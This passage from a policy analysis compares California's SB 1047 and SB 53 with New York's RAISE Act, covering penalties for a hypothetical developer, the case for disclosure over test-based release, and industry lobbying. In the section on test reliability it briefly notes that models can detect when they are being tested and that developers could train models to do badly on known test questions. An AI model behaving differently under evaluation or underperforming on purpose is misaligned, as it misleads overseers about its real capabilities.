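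New York's first draft, printed in March 2025, also scaled its penalties, with maximums of 5 and 15 per cent of the total computing cost of all the developer's frontier models. If Calder had trained only this one, the maximums would have been $15 million and $45 million. If it had spent $1 billion on frontier models altogether, they would have been $50 million and $150 million. The fixed amounts in the passed bill were already lower for the biggest spenders, and the amendment then cut those amounts by nine-tenths. Morrison Foerster's lawyers said this last cut brought the penalties closer to California's.

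The final penalties are small for a company of Calder's size, which takes in about $55 million a day, or $1 million every 26 minutes. The cost of delay is a more relevant comparison. If the new model would add a tenth to Calder's revenue, each day of waiting costs about $5.5 million, more than five times SB 53's maximum for a single violation. The enrolled bill's $30 million would have equalled less than six days of delay, and its $90 million about 16 days. None of these penalties would by itself make a long delay the cheaper choice, although a company also has its reputation and possible lawsuits to consider.

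The total penalty could rise with the number of violations. AGORA's copy of SB 53 sets the maximum "per violation" without defining what counts as one. If Calder launched in breach of its framework, misled the public about it and published its justification late, the attorney general could seek up to $3 million for three violations. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), the amending bill, the same three could cost up to $7 million if a court treated the second and third as "subsequent", though it might reserve that word for violations after an earlier judgment. Both laws would apply to a launch in both states, so the combined maximum would be $10 million.

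Finally, suppose that Calder follows its framework, an attacker gets past the filters, and 200 people die. Under the enrolled SB 1047, the deaths would have met the condition for the penalty. If a court had found that the release broke the ban or that Calder had not taken reasonable care, it could also have awarded damages and punitive damages, with no stated cap. The original RAISE Act would have allowed the $10 million penalty and an injunction but no damages, and only if the deployment had created an unreasonable risk. Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, Calder would owe no penalty if it had told the truth and reported the deaths on time, but the victims' families could still sue under general negligence law.

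## Why did officials and experts prefer disclosure to test-based release?

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to cover. The experts he then asked for advice recommended disclosure backed by outside checks and left open what rules should follow. Neither he nor the experts argued against test-based release. The fullest case for regulating a company's procedures instead of its results comes from a theory that two scholars set out in 2003. Frontier AI fits that theory only in part, and the enacted laws leave out some of what it requires.

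### What Newsom objected to

In his veto message of 29 September 2024, Newsom (2024) criticized SB 1047 for selecting models by computing operations and training cost. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, such as whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, so a large model doing the most basic tasks would have faced "stringent standards". *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* (Crouse, 2024) quotes his office as concluding that the bill "falls short of providing a flexible, comprehensive solution".

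Newsom came closest to discussing the bill's conditions on release when he referred to "stringent standards." He did not mention the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, the duty of reasonable care or the required tests. He agreed that "Safety protocols must be adopted" and that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he accepted that the state might have to act without Congress. But he wanted any rules to be based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading, and he pointed to the guidance on national security risks that the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body, was then developing.

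His reasoning only partly supports test-based release. He suggested that regulators might "evaluate the system's actual risks" regardless of a model's size, and a dangerous-capability evaluation comes much closer to doing that than counting operations does. But his demand for more science first would have weighed against setting a pass mark in 2024.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the safeguards Newsom described mostly meant "have a policy at all, tell us what it is and then follow it." That describes SB 53 better than SB 1047, which also had the ban and the duty of care. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had defended the June 2024 version of the ban as a rule for "extreme cases" only, and argued that the required risk assessments broadly matched what developers already claimed to do.

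A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which still selects models by the number of operations used to train them, regardless of how people use them. The law therefore kept the feature he had criticized but left out conditions on release, which he had not mentioned. His stated reasons cannot fully explain that outcome, and industry lobbying and federal pressure may explain more of it.

### What the expert report recommended

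Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, to lead a report on how the state should govern AI. Their group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses and issued the final text on 17 June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) says it does not argue for or against any particular legislation and describes its approach as "trust but verify". SB 53's findings cite the report.

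The case for disclosure began with how little the public knew. In the 2024 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores 14 major developers on what they make public, the average score was 47 per cent for risks, 31 per cent for measures to reduce them and 15 per cent for the models' effects once in use. The working group reasoned that companies already produce much of this information for themselves, so publishing it would cost them little. The state could use it to buy AI systems more carefully, write better rules and direct its limited enforcement staff to the right companies. The group also expected companies to compete on safety once outsiders could see which ones were falling behind.

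The group did not think disclosure was enough. A developer can publish only what it knows, and the group doubted that developers alone could fully understand the risks of their own models. It therefore recommended evaluation by independent third parties. Because some companies' terms of service forbid safety research, it also recommended legal protection for the evaluators. More than 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for such protection. The group also suggested that policymakers consider protecting employees who report dangerous conduct that breaks a company's policy but no law. For incidents, it proposed mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, covering a narrow list of harms that the state could expand as it learned more.

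SB 53 followed the "trust" half of this advice more closely than the "verify" half. It leaves outside evaluation to each developer's framework and does not protect outside researchers if a company bans them.

#### Test results as a threshold

The working group came closest to discussing test-based release when it considered how a law should determine which companies it covers. It looked at four measures: the size of the company, the cost of training, the model's results in risk evaluations, and the model's impact on society. It cautioned against general measures of company size, noting that DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, had built a very influential model. SB 53's revenue threshold for the heavier duties is a measure of that kind. The group accepted computing operations as an "initial filter" for finding developers that deserved a closer look.

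The group called thresholds that use risk evaluations "promising" but asked which evaluations were trustworthy enough. It also noted that a developer knows its model's results only after training, which is too late for any duty that starts before training. California's legislature had faced the same problem in 2024 with SB 1047's exemption. An evaluation gate avoids this problem because it applies at release, when the results exist. Another of the group's points favors tests, since outsiders with access can rerun an evaluation, whereas checking how much computing a company used requires monitoring its data centers.

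The group wrote that disclosure about safety practices would help show whether the state needed to do more to reduce risk "to acceptable levels". It did not specify what further requirements might involve, and it neither proposed nor rejected requiring models to pass evaluations before release.

#### The historical cases

The group took its main lessons from the internet, tobacco and energy. The internet's early engineers designed it for a small, trusted community. In 1988 a graduate student's experimental program, the Morris worm, compromised 5 to 10 per cent of connected machines within a day, and policymakers responded to such incidents one at a time without reforming the underlying security. Tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful while publicly stressing doubt. In energy, a 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute warned of melting ice caps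 and rising seas, and ExxonMobil's researchers later forecast global warming fairly accurately while the company called such projections uncertain.

The tobacco and energy cases are good arguments for compulsory disclosure because companies in both hid what they knew. Several commenters on the draft objected that AI companies publish safety reports voluntarily and are more cooperative than tobacco or oil companies were. The group replied that it did not mean to equate the companies' motives. The tobacco case also shows how a weak disclosure rule can fail. The first federal rule, in 1966, required a one-line warning on cigarette packets that smoking "may be hazardous to your health", and weaker federal rules later overrode stronger state ones.

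The group's examples of regulation that worked were pesticides, building codes and seat belts, none of which relies mainly on disclosure. Regulators assess a pesticide's toxicity studies, California's building code limits the height of each household stair to 7.5 inches, and a 1968 federal rule made seat belts compulsory in new cars. The pesticide rules resemble an evaluation gate, although they allow conditional approval and emergency exemptions. The group acknowledged that pesticides, buildings and cars are easier to confine to one territory than computing is. It may matter more that regulators arrived at safe stair heights "through significant trial and error", which would be an unacceptable way to set the pass mark for a biological weapons test.

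### When a regulator should regulate planning

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) classifies rules by the stage of a company's work at which they apply. For a meat plant, a technology-based rule might require a certain kind of refrigerator. A performance-based rule might limit the bacteria in the finished product. A management-based rule would require the plant to work out where contamination could enter, write a plan to control it, and keep records. An evaluation gate is a performance-based rule because it specifies a result and leaves the method to the company. The duty to write and follow a safety framework is management-based.

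They argued that management-based regulation makes most sense when the regulator finds it hard to measure the outcome it cares about, which rules out performance standards, and when the regulated companies differ widely or change quickly, which rules out requiring a standard technology. In that situation, companies know much more than the regulator about their own risks and how to reduce them, so the regulator has reason to use their knowledge.

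Food and chemicals met both conditions. Meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the laboratory results arrive, and no test can show in advance whether a chemical plant will avoid a rare explosion. The US rules on chemical accidents covered tens of thousands of sites, all different from one another.

#### How a company responds

The theory adds a requirement for the government, which must be able to make companies plan seriously and then act on the plan. Coglianese and Lazer modeled this as two decisions. The company first decides whether to plan. Once it knows what the plan involves, it decides whether to carry it out. Its payoffs are:

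- without a plan, −P₁, where P₁ is the expected penalty for not having one;
- with a plan that it ignores, −C − P₂, where C is the cost of planning and P₂ is the expected penalty for not following the plan;
- with a plan that it carries out, −C + M, where M is the company's gain from doing so, or its loss if M is negative.

An expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. A company that cares only about money will carry out its plan if M is greater than −P₂. Suppose the framework of Calder, the invented company from the earlier comparison, requires it to spend $3 million on safeguards that bring in no revenue, so M is −$3 million. If California can fine Calder $1 million for the violation and has an even chance of catching it, P₂ is $500,000, and Calder can expect to save $2.5 million by breaking its promise. Damage to its reputation could still make breaking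 the promise more expensive than keeping it.

Enforcement can also discourage a company from looking for problems. In one example, planning has a 10 per cent chance of uncovering a change worth $1 million to the company, so planning is worth up to $100,000. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that planning will uncover a measure that helps only the public, and the regulator will force the company to carry it out at a cost of $2 million, the expected value of planning falls to minus $100,000, so the company prefers not to plan. The regulator can correct this by setting the penalty for not planning higher than the cost of planning plus $100,000.

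SB 53 penalizes a large developer for having no framework, but a developer that fears the result of a particular test can leave that test out of its framework and still comply. The law therefore discourages narrow frameworks much less than it discourages having no framework.

#### The record in other industries

The results of management-based rules were encouraging but hard to interpret. After the Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry plants to write hazard plans in the late 1990s, it found 10 to 60 per cent less salmonella, depending on the product. Illnesses from seven major foodborne bacteria fell by 23 per cent between 1996 and 2001. Other changes over the same period could account for part of these improvements. Massachusetts required companies to plan reductions in toxic chemicals, but not to carry out the plans, and reported a 41 per cent fall in use during the 1990s.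 However, many neighboring states without such a law also cut their toxic emissions faster than the national average.

Compliance was poor. Three years into a similar program, most fish processors still had plans that broke the rules. Department of Agriculture reviewers examined 47 meat and poultry plants in depth and found significant violations in 44, nearly always because the company had not fully analyzed its hazards. Inspectors worked at these plants continuously, but they could check only whether a plant was following its plan, not whether the plan was adequate. Two of the largest inspection offices expected to take up to five more years to review all their plants' plans.

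### How well frontier AI fits the theory

Frontier AI clearly meets the condition about knowledge, since developers know far more about their models than any state agency does. It also meets the condition about change over time, because training methods and model abilities change quickly.

It is harder to say whether regulators can measure the outcome. Nobody can usefully count catastrophes, but Coglianese and Lazer allowed for a performance standard if the regulator has an inexpensive substitute measure that tracks the outcome closely. The main disagreement over gates is whether dangerous-capability evaluations are such a measure. Calder's scores of 8 steps without the filters and 3 with them are informative, but neither is the probability that someone will make a weapon.

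Differences between companies matter less in AI than in the food industry. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) nonetheless applied the theory to AI because they considered the technology too varied and changeable for fixed rules. AI drives cars, recommends social media posts and sorts job applications, each with different risks, and people can put a general-purpose model to almost any use. Coglianese and Crum concluded that uniform performance tests suit such models badly. They preferred to require each company to manage its own risks under continuing human supervision, and compared this to walking a dog on a leash.

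Coglianese and Crum's argument is strongest against a single test for everything AI might do, but the California and New York bills concern a short list of disasters. Coglianese and Crum accept that regulators could reasonably hold an AI braking system to the standard test for brakes, because the task is narrow. Helping a novice make a nerve agent is also a fairly narrow task, even if the model has many other uses. A state could apply the same nerve agent test to every frontier model, so the variety of uses does not by itself rule out test-based release for the worst harms.

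The last requirement is that companies have a motive to avoid disasters. They do, but their interests only partly overlap with the public's. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened its analysis of SB 1047 with a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned that these companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". If the employees are right, the government has to make companies both plan and carry out their plans, which under the theory is the most demanding case for a regulator.

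### Are the tests good enough for a gate?

One argument against test-based release was that existing tests are unreliable, so requiring models to pass them would block safe models and let dangerous ones through. Bommasani and colleagues described evaluation methods in 2025 as "nascent and ad hoc" and warned that models can often detect when they are being tested, so a test may understate what a model would do in real use. They also reported that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists. A law barring models that outperformed the average expert would have kept o3 off the market, although the comparison does not show that a novice could make a weapon with its help.

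Wrongly blocking a safe model counts more heavily against a release gate than missing a dangerous one. If a test misses a dangerous ability, the company releases the model, as it could have done without the gate. The gate is then useless, but it does harm only if people become less careful because of it, which is a version of Newsom's worry about false security. Blocking a safe model is a harm that the gate itself creates, so defenders of a gate mainly need tests that seldom raise false alarms. They could also set the threshold for blocking so high that only an extremely dangerous model would reach it. Such a gate would catch few models, but it would be easier to justify.

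Immature tests also weaken the case for disclosure, because the thresholds in companies' own frameworks typically rely on the same sort of evaluation. If the science is too weak for a state to set a threshold, it is not obvious why a company's threshold deserves more confidence. A company does have the advantage of being able to correct a bad threshold within days, but it can use the same freedom to loosen a good one.

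### Does a state have the staff and access?

A state that required models to pass tests would need access to each model before release and staff who could run the tests, or at least check them. Neither California nor New York had an agency with that access and staff when the bills passed.

This objection is weaker than it looks because there are probably only a few large frontier developers. Coglianese and Lazer compared Canada, where regulators approved fish processors' plans in advance, with the United States, where a poorly funded agency checked them afterwards. They concluded that advance approval becomes prohibitively expensive when there are many sites for each official. The state could also charge developers for the work, as New York now does for registration and as the June 2024 version of SB 1047 would have done for its new office. Bommasani and colleagues suggested that states could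 use the technical staff of federal AI institutes for standardized evaluations, although a state would then depend on federal cooperation.

Scarce expertise is the harder problem, and it affects frameworks as well as tests. The meat inspectors had all the access they needed and still could not judge a hazard plan. If a state cannot assess a biological weapons test, it probably cannot tell whether a framework includes a good one. SB 53 avoids this problem by not requiring officials to approve a framework's quality, which also makes the law cheaper to run and easier to satisfy.

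The bills lacked powers that regulators have over drugs and autonomous cars. A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration has reviewed its clinical trials and approved it. In California, a manufacturer needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test autonomous cars on public roads, and further permits to test them without a driver or to deploy them for public use. The department can suspend those permits, as it did with Cruise's in October 2023 after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian. In both systems, officials can refuse approval, evidence accumulates in stages before the public is fully exposed, and regulators can count outcomes such as recoveries or crashes. Neither system depends on one score, since the drug agency weighs benefits against harms and the department relies partly on the manufacturer's own certification.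 No version of the three bills gave an official the power to refuse a release because the model was too dangerous, or required a company to release a model in stages.

### Would a fixed test go out of date?

Coglianese and Crum argue that regulators can write fixed rules only if they know the right actions and outcomes in advance, and that AI changes too quickly for that. A test that separated dangerous models from safe ones one year might be irrelevant the next. Developers who knew the questions could also train a model to do badly on them without removing the underlying ability.

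A legislature can avoid most of the first problem by naming a body to choose the test instead of writing the test into the statute, much as SB 1047 left its compute thresholds to a state agency. In the European Union's AI Act, 10^25 operations is only the default threshold for the strictest duties on general-purpose models. The regulator can consider other criteria, including capability evaluations, and a scientific panel can alert it to a model below the threshold that may warrant those duties. This flexibility creates uncertainty for companies, because the pass mark might change during an expensive training run.

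Officials could limit cheating by keeping the questions secret and replacing them regularly, as many professional examiners do. A model that can always tell when it is being tested would be harder to deal with. That problem applies equally to the tests a company runs for its own framework, where the company also chooses the questions and can move the threshold, as Calder did.

### Does disclosure prepare the way for stricter rules?

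Stricter rules may become necessary, and the last argument for disclosure is that it would help a later legislature write them well. Lawmakers do not yet know which rules would reduce the risk, and the companies hold most of the information needed to find out. If companies publish their methods and results and report incidents, lawmakers will have evidence to work from. Bommasani and colleagues made gathering such evidence one of the main purposes of their recommendations.

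Disclosure works only if the published information can be compared. Suppose one company reports how many steps novices completed, another reports the verdict of two outside teams, and a third reports that its leadership reviewed a range of evidence. A legislator who reads all three learns something about each company but cannot rank the models or choose a pass mark. If the companies ran the same tests, the evidence would be much better, even if release did not depend on the results. The working group wanted "clear standards developed by policymakers" for what companies publish, but SB 53 provides only a list of subjects.

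Disclosure also carries a legal risk that its supporters sometimes overlook, because a company could argue that a duty to publish violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak. The working group advised that courts are more likely to uphold a duty to publish information that is "purely factual and uncontroversial". A test score fits that description better than an account of how a company approaches catastrophic risk.

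The group's historical examples give a reason to doubt that weak rules lead to strong ones. The group concluded from the history of the internet that early choices are hard to undo, and from the history of tobacco that a modest first rule can prevent a better one. New York is a partial counterexample, since Governor Hochul weakened the RAISE Act but is already discussing additions to it.

### The case against disclosure alone

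Critics of disclosure object that, without a minimum standard, the law endorses whatever a company chooses to write. Bommasani and colleagues addressed a version of this objection that scholars call "transparency washing", in which companies publish information instead of making real changes. They answered that journalists, researchers and officials can act on public information, and that disclosure works best when someone has a concrete plan for using it. They also warned that readers may mistake published test results for an assurance of safety. That risk probably grows when a statute requires publication.

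The case for disclosure is fairly strong for a company that cares about its reputation and much weaker for one that customers choose on price. It also depends on how bad the published framework looks. A company that wrote "we will not test for this" would attract attention, but a promise of "proportionate safeguards" sounds responsible to nearly everyone except specialists.

Food regulators addressed the same weakness by combining the two kinds of rule. Meat plants write their own plans, but the Department of Agriculture also sets limits for E. coli and salmonella, and the food rules hold a company responsible for shipping contaminated products regardless of its plan. Coglianese and Lazer describe such limits as inadequate on their own, because inspectors test only a few samples, but useful alongside the plans. The ban on unreasonable risk in SB 1047 and in the original RAISE Act would have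 been a similar backstop for frontier models. The two enacted laws require plans but lack this backstop, so lawmakers can learn little about how plans would perform alone from the food safety record, which reflects both kinds of rule.

The other criticism concerns time. An international expert report that the California working group relied on described an "evidence dilemma", in which rules based on little evidence may prove useless, while waiting for more may leave society unprepared. The working group leaned towards acting early. It observed that people can predict the harm from a nuclear weapon without watching one explode, and that if those who fear the most extreme risks are right, inaction would be extremely harmful. Supporters of test-based release could cite both remarks, but so could supporters of disclosure, who would argue that it is the form of early action that does the least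 damage if the fears prove wrong.

Supporters and critics of disclosure disagree mainly about how much warning there will be. If dangerous models first cause small, visible accidents, lawmakers will learn from incident reports what to prohibit before anything worse happens. If the first serious misuse is a pandemic, the reports will arrive too late to help. Neither enacted law specifies what evidence would justify a stricter rule.

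## How far did industry opposition and federal pressure shape the laws?

Industry opposition changed all three bills, but the record is much clearer about what companies asked for than about why lawmakers and governors agreed. The clearest case is from August 2024, when SB 1047's author dropped the duty to name passing test results in advance after several organizations objected to it. In New York, Governor Hochul pressed for California's text after heavy lobbying, but her motives can only be inferred. Federal pressure had less visible effect on the wording. Congress rejected a ban on state AI laws in July 2025, and by the time President Trump signed an order against such laws that December, SB 53 was law and Hochul had proposed her changes.

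### Who objected to SB 1047, and why

OpenAI objected to California regulating frontier models at all. In a letter of 21 August 2024, OpenAI (2024) told Senator Wiener that these models raise questions of national security and competitiveness that the federal government should handle, while states should deal with matters such as bias in hiring, deepfakes and data centers. Wiener replied that the company had not criticized a single provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, because although OpenAI objected to state agencies enforcing safety protocols, it proposed no amendments and did not mention the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk.

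In June 2024, a Meta executive wrote that no benchmarks existed for the safety testing the bill called for, as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, made a similar argument in a letter on 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She wrote that without standardized evaluations no developer could confirm with confidence that a model could cause a critical harm. This is a serious objection to any rule that ties release to tests, and it would have been even stronger against an evaluation gate. Lofgren also claimed that the bill made companies adhere to voluntary guidance from industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but since June it had required them only to consider such guidance.

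Developers who publish models for anyone to download worried about how others might use them. On 8 August, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) compared these developers to the maker of a word processor, who cannot give assurances that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. They asked Wiener to define "reasonable assurance" more precisely and to reconsider the duty to identify specific tests and results that would provide it, especially for modified copies of a model.

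Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, made the broadest attack on the bill. It argued that the bill would cover start-ups as training budgets grew, that its penalties would deter innovation and that parts of it were unconstitutional. The firm also argued that lawyers would advise companies to list every conceivable risk in their certificates, which would make the certificates less informative. This objection applies to disclosure laws too. The firm cited research on financial reporting which found that analysts make worse decisions once companies disclose more than a certain amount.

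The bill's supporters answered that it mostly held companies to what they had already promised. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The industry was divided, with the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) recording support from "a host of tech companies" in April. When the Assembly passed the bill, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action accused large technology companies of having put profits before the public interest for decades (*Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety*, 2024). A week earlier, Anthropic had made a more specific case, pointing out that some developers still had no safety protocol, that others were vague about theirs, and that nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its test results.

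### Anthropic's letter and the August amendments

On 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) wrote to the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it would support SB 1047 if the legislature made a long list of changes. It proposed requiring developers of the most expensive models to write and publish a safety protocol, without letting the state decide its contents. Under this proposal, the state could act before any harm occurred only if a company failed to publish or implement its protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a weak protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability even if someone else had misused the model.

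Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so the state might enforce the wrong ones. The company's own protocol was less than a year old, and applying it to a product launch had revealed many ambiguities.

Wiener amended the bill in mid-August and said the changes took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the amended bill and the law California enacted a year later.

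| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 after the August amendments | SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No state control over the protocol's contents | Reasonable care still required; state guidance advisory | Company writes its own framework and must follow it |
| Little enforcement before harm | Penalties only after harm or an imminent threat; injunctions possible earlier | Penalties for breaking the disclosure rules or the company's own framework |
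| Shared liability if a weak protocol contributes to a catastrophe | Protocol's quality counts in judging reasonable care | No such rule |
| No Frontier Model Division | Gone; an existing agency takes over its main tasks | No new regulator |
| Less detail about tests before training | Tests and results recorded before release | Summaries published at release |
| Incident reports within 15 days, not 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
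| No rule on uniform prices | Gone | No such rule |
| No customer checks by cloud companies | Checks still required | No such rule |

The match between the first two columns does not prove that Anthropic caused each change, because other groups had asked for some of them. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsors, wrote that Wiener dropped the pricing rule because of complaints from start-ups and larger companies, and the Frontier Model Division because of worries about institutional overhead.

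The amendment on tests mattered most for the question of release. Until August, a protocol had to name in advance the results that would give reasonable assurance of safety. Anthropic called it impractical to describe every test in reproducible detail before a training run that might last months, and the open-model developers had objected to naming sufficient results at all. Calvin gave a reason similar to Anthropic's, that testing can be iterative and a developer may not be able to specify its tests before training.

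That reason does not justify the whole change. If developers could not choose tests before training, the bill could have let them choose the tests and the pass mark after training but before they saw any scores. Instead, the amended bill required them only to record the tests they used and the results. Companies asked for the change and the sponsor explained it, so the loss of the advance pass mark is one of the best-documented effects of industry opposition on any of the three bills.

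#### What the concessions bought

The amendments won over few opponents. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the new text as halfway between the original bill and its own version. It wrote that the benefits now probably outweighed the costs, though it was not certain, and it did not endorse the bill. It still worried that the attorney general could seek injunctions before any harm occurred and that the rules for auditors might bring back prescriptive standards.

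Two days later, the California Chamber of Commerce told Assembly members in its *Floor Alert* (2024) that no amount of "fine-tuning" could fix the bill. The Chamber asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if the developer could not rule out misuse by others. It probably could, since reasonable care does not require a guarantee against harm.

Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, another California Democrat in Congress, also remained opposed. In a 19 August letter to the Assembly's speaker, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) praised the amendments for adding flexibility and clarity but argued that AI safety was an unsolved technical problem and that the state should defer to Congress. They also said they liked the bill's public computing cluster, whistleblower protection and new public reporting requirements.

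Those three parts closely match the outline of SB 53, which began as a bill on whistleblowers and the computing cluster and gained its public reporting duties in July 2025. He may have rebuilt the bill from the pieces its critics had accepted, but the expert report Newsom had commissioned also recommended transparency, which explains the July addition at least as well. Whistleblower protection had met little resistance from the start. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) noted that Meta, Microsoft and Google had barely mentioned it in lengthy letters to lawmakers.

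### Did the opponents cause the veto?

Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 because it selected models by size and cost and so missed smaller dangerous ones. The Chamber had made the same argument in an alert five weeks before the veto, writing that a focus on computing power and cost made the bill both too broad and too narrow, because cheaper models could cause the same harms unchecked. On 15 August, eight California Democrats in the US House had also written to Newsom with their concerns, and according to OpenAI they encouraged him to veto the bill if it passed in its existing form.

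The objection was common, so Newsom did not necessarily take his reasoning from the Chamber. SB 53 is better evidence of which objections shaped the law. It still selects models by computing operations, which he had criticized, but it leaves out the vetoed bill's duty of reasonable care, ban on release, shutdown requirement and customer checks for cloud companies. The changes therefore fit the opponents' complaints better than the veto message. But Newsom may have weighed objections that he did not put in writing, and Wiener may have removed provisions unprompted to avoid another veto.

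### SB 53: a bill that a developer could endorse

SB 53 divided the industry. Senator Scott Wiener's office presented it as a way to make the voluntary commitments of Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic binding, so that companies that kept them would not be at a disadvantage. The Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations still objected in September 2025, after Wiener had narrowed the bill considerably. Andreessen Horowitz worked to weaken it, according to City & State New York (2025).

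OpenAI took a middle position, asking Newsom in August 2025 to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had joined the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or signed a safety agreement with a federal agency. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after amendments removed the words "in specific detail". It contrasted the bill's disclosure requirements with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the earlier bill. It said it would have preferred federal rules, but that progress toward powerful AI would not pause until Washington acted.

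SB 53 as enacted grants nearly all of Anthropic's July 2024 requests except the liability rule, which the company had called the core of its proposal. In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic had warned that if the law required only transparency, companies could announce very weak practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval. It recommended adding harder incentives, such as stronger liability or regulation through insurers. SB 53 fines a company that breaks its own framework, but that gives the company no reason to write a demanding one. Anthropic may have decided that a partial law was better than none.

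In the same letter, Anthropic suggested that more prescriptive rules could make sense once best practices were established, perhaps in as little as two to three years. The earliest date in that range was August 2026. Anthropic's argument against prescription therefore depended on the state of the science in 2024, while OpenAI's argument that regulation should be federal would apply however good the tests became.

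### How New York ended up with California's text

The RAISE Act had already lost its outside audit requirement and its whistleblower section before Hochul acted on it. Bores said his office believed that New York's labor law already protected most or all of the conduct that section covered, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

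The larger change came in December, when Hochul returned the bill with its whole text crossed out and replaced with language from SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) and Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an*. Both relied on unnamed people who had reviewed the document, but Bloomberg Government saw the proposal itself and described it in much the same way in *NY’s Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025). The evidence that she also threatened a veto is weaker. MultiState reports the threat secondhand, and when City & State New York asked about a veto, her spokesperson did not directly address the question. But she returned the rewritten bill a few days before her deadline, so she hardly needed to threaten a veto explicitly.

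According to City & State New York (2025), the sponsors kept their 72-hour deadline for incident reports, which Hochul had proposed to lengthen to California's 15 days, and won the stricter wording on frameworks and the new oversight office.

During negotiations, New York's RAISE Act lost its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, nine-tenths of its maximum penalties, and its coverage of smaller models trained on the output of larger ones. The negotiations also added fees that large developers must pay to fund the regulator. MultiState notes that these fees were in neither SB 53 nor any earlier version of the bill.

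#### Lobbying, campaign money and Hochul's reasons

Andrew Gounardes, the Senate sponsor of New York's bill, claimed that it had passed despite millions of dollars in lobbying by large technology companies (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, 2025). According to The American Prospect, a group aligned with Andreessen Horowitz texted New Yorkers, urging them to oppose it. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the changes to the bill to a conflict between industry pressure and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules.

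The money spent against Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan, came from the same circle. Leading the Future, a political committee that had received millions from Andreessen Horowitz, pledged $100 million to keep candidates who favored regulation out of Congress. The pledge covered the whole country, so only part of it could have gone towards defeating him. It also could not have changed his bill directly, because the legislature had passed it in June and he defended it in the December negotiations. It might have influenced Hochul, who faced re-election in 2026 and, as City & State New York pointed out, could have become a target herself.

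No document shows that Governor Hochul acted for that reason. Supporters of the bill had also held a fundraiser for her, and unnamed sources in The American Prospect suggested that she delayed her decision to get as much as possible from both sides. That allegation about her motives does not explain why she chose California's text over the legislature's.

Governor Hochul's stated reasons for the changes were that the original bill was too vague and that two large states should share a benchmark. Both are plausible, since "unreasonable risk" was a vague standard and companies would otherwise have had to satisfy two different laws. But she could have fixed the vagueness by defining the term, or by listing factors for judging it as SB 1047 did for reasonable care. Dropping the ban and cutting the penalties by nine-tenths went further than either reason required. Industry pressure probably explains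 the difference, since these provisions would have cost companies the most.

### What the federal government did

In May 2025, the US House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for 10 years. The Senate turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money and then, on 1 July, voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Wiener added the transparency requirements to SB 53 a week later. The vote had removed the most immediate threat to any such law, but the expert report had come out two weeks before the vote, so it is unclear from the timing alone whether the vote or the report prompted him.

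Supporters of a national rule then turned to the president. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It told the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered too burdensome and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with such laws. It also asked officials to draft a bill for Congress that would override conflicting state laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the order could work only through lawsuits, withheld funding and a future act of Congress.

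Trump's executive order may have affected the New York negotiations, because Hochul was revising the bill that week and the administration's plans were already public. It could have pushed her in either direction. Copying California's law gave the administration less reason to complain of a patchwork of state rules, but signing any bill defied the order. Bores claimed in the signing announcement, reproduced by EIN Presswire, to have defeated Trump's attempt to stop the act through executive action. That claim was premature, since the administration could still sue after the law took effect.

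By November 2026, neither Congress nor a court had stopped New York from preparing to enforce its act.

#### SB 53's clause on federal standards

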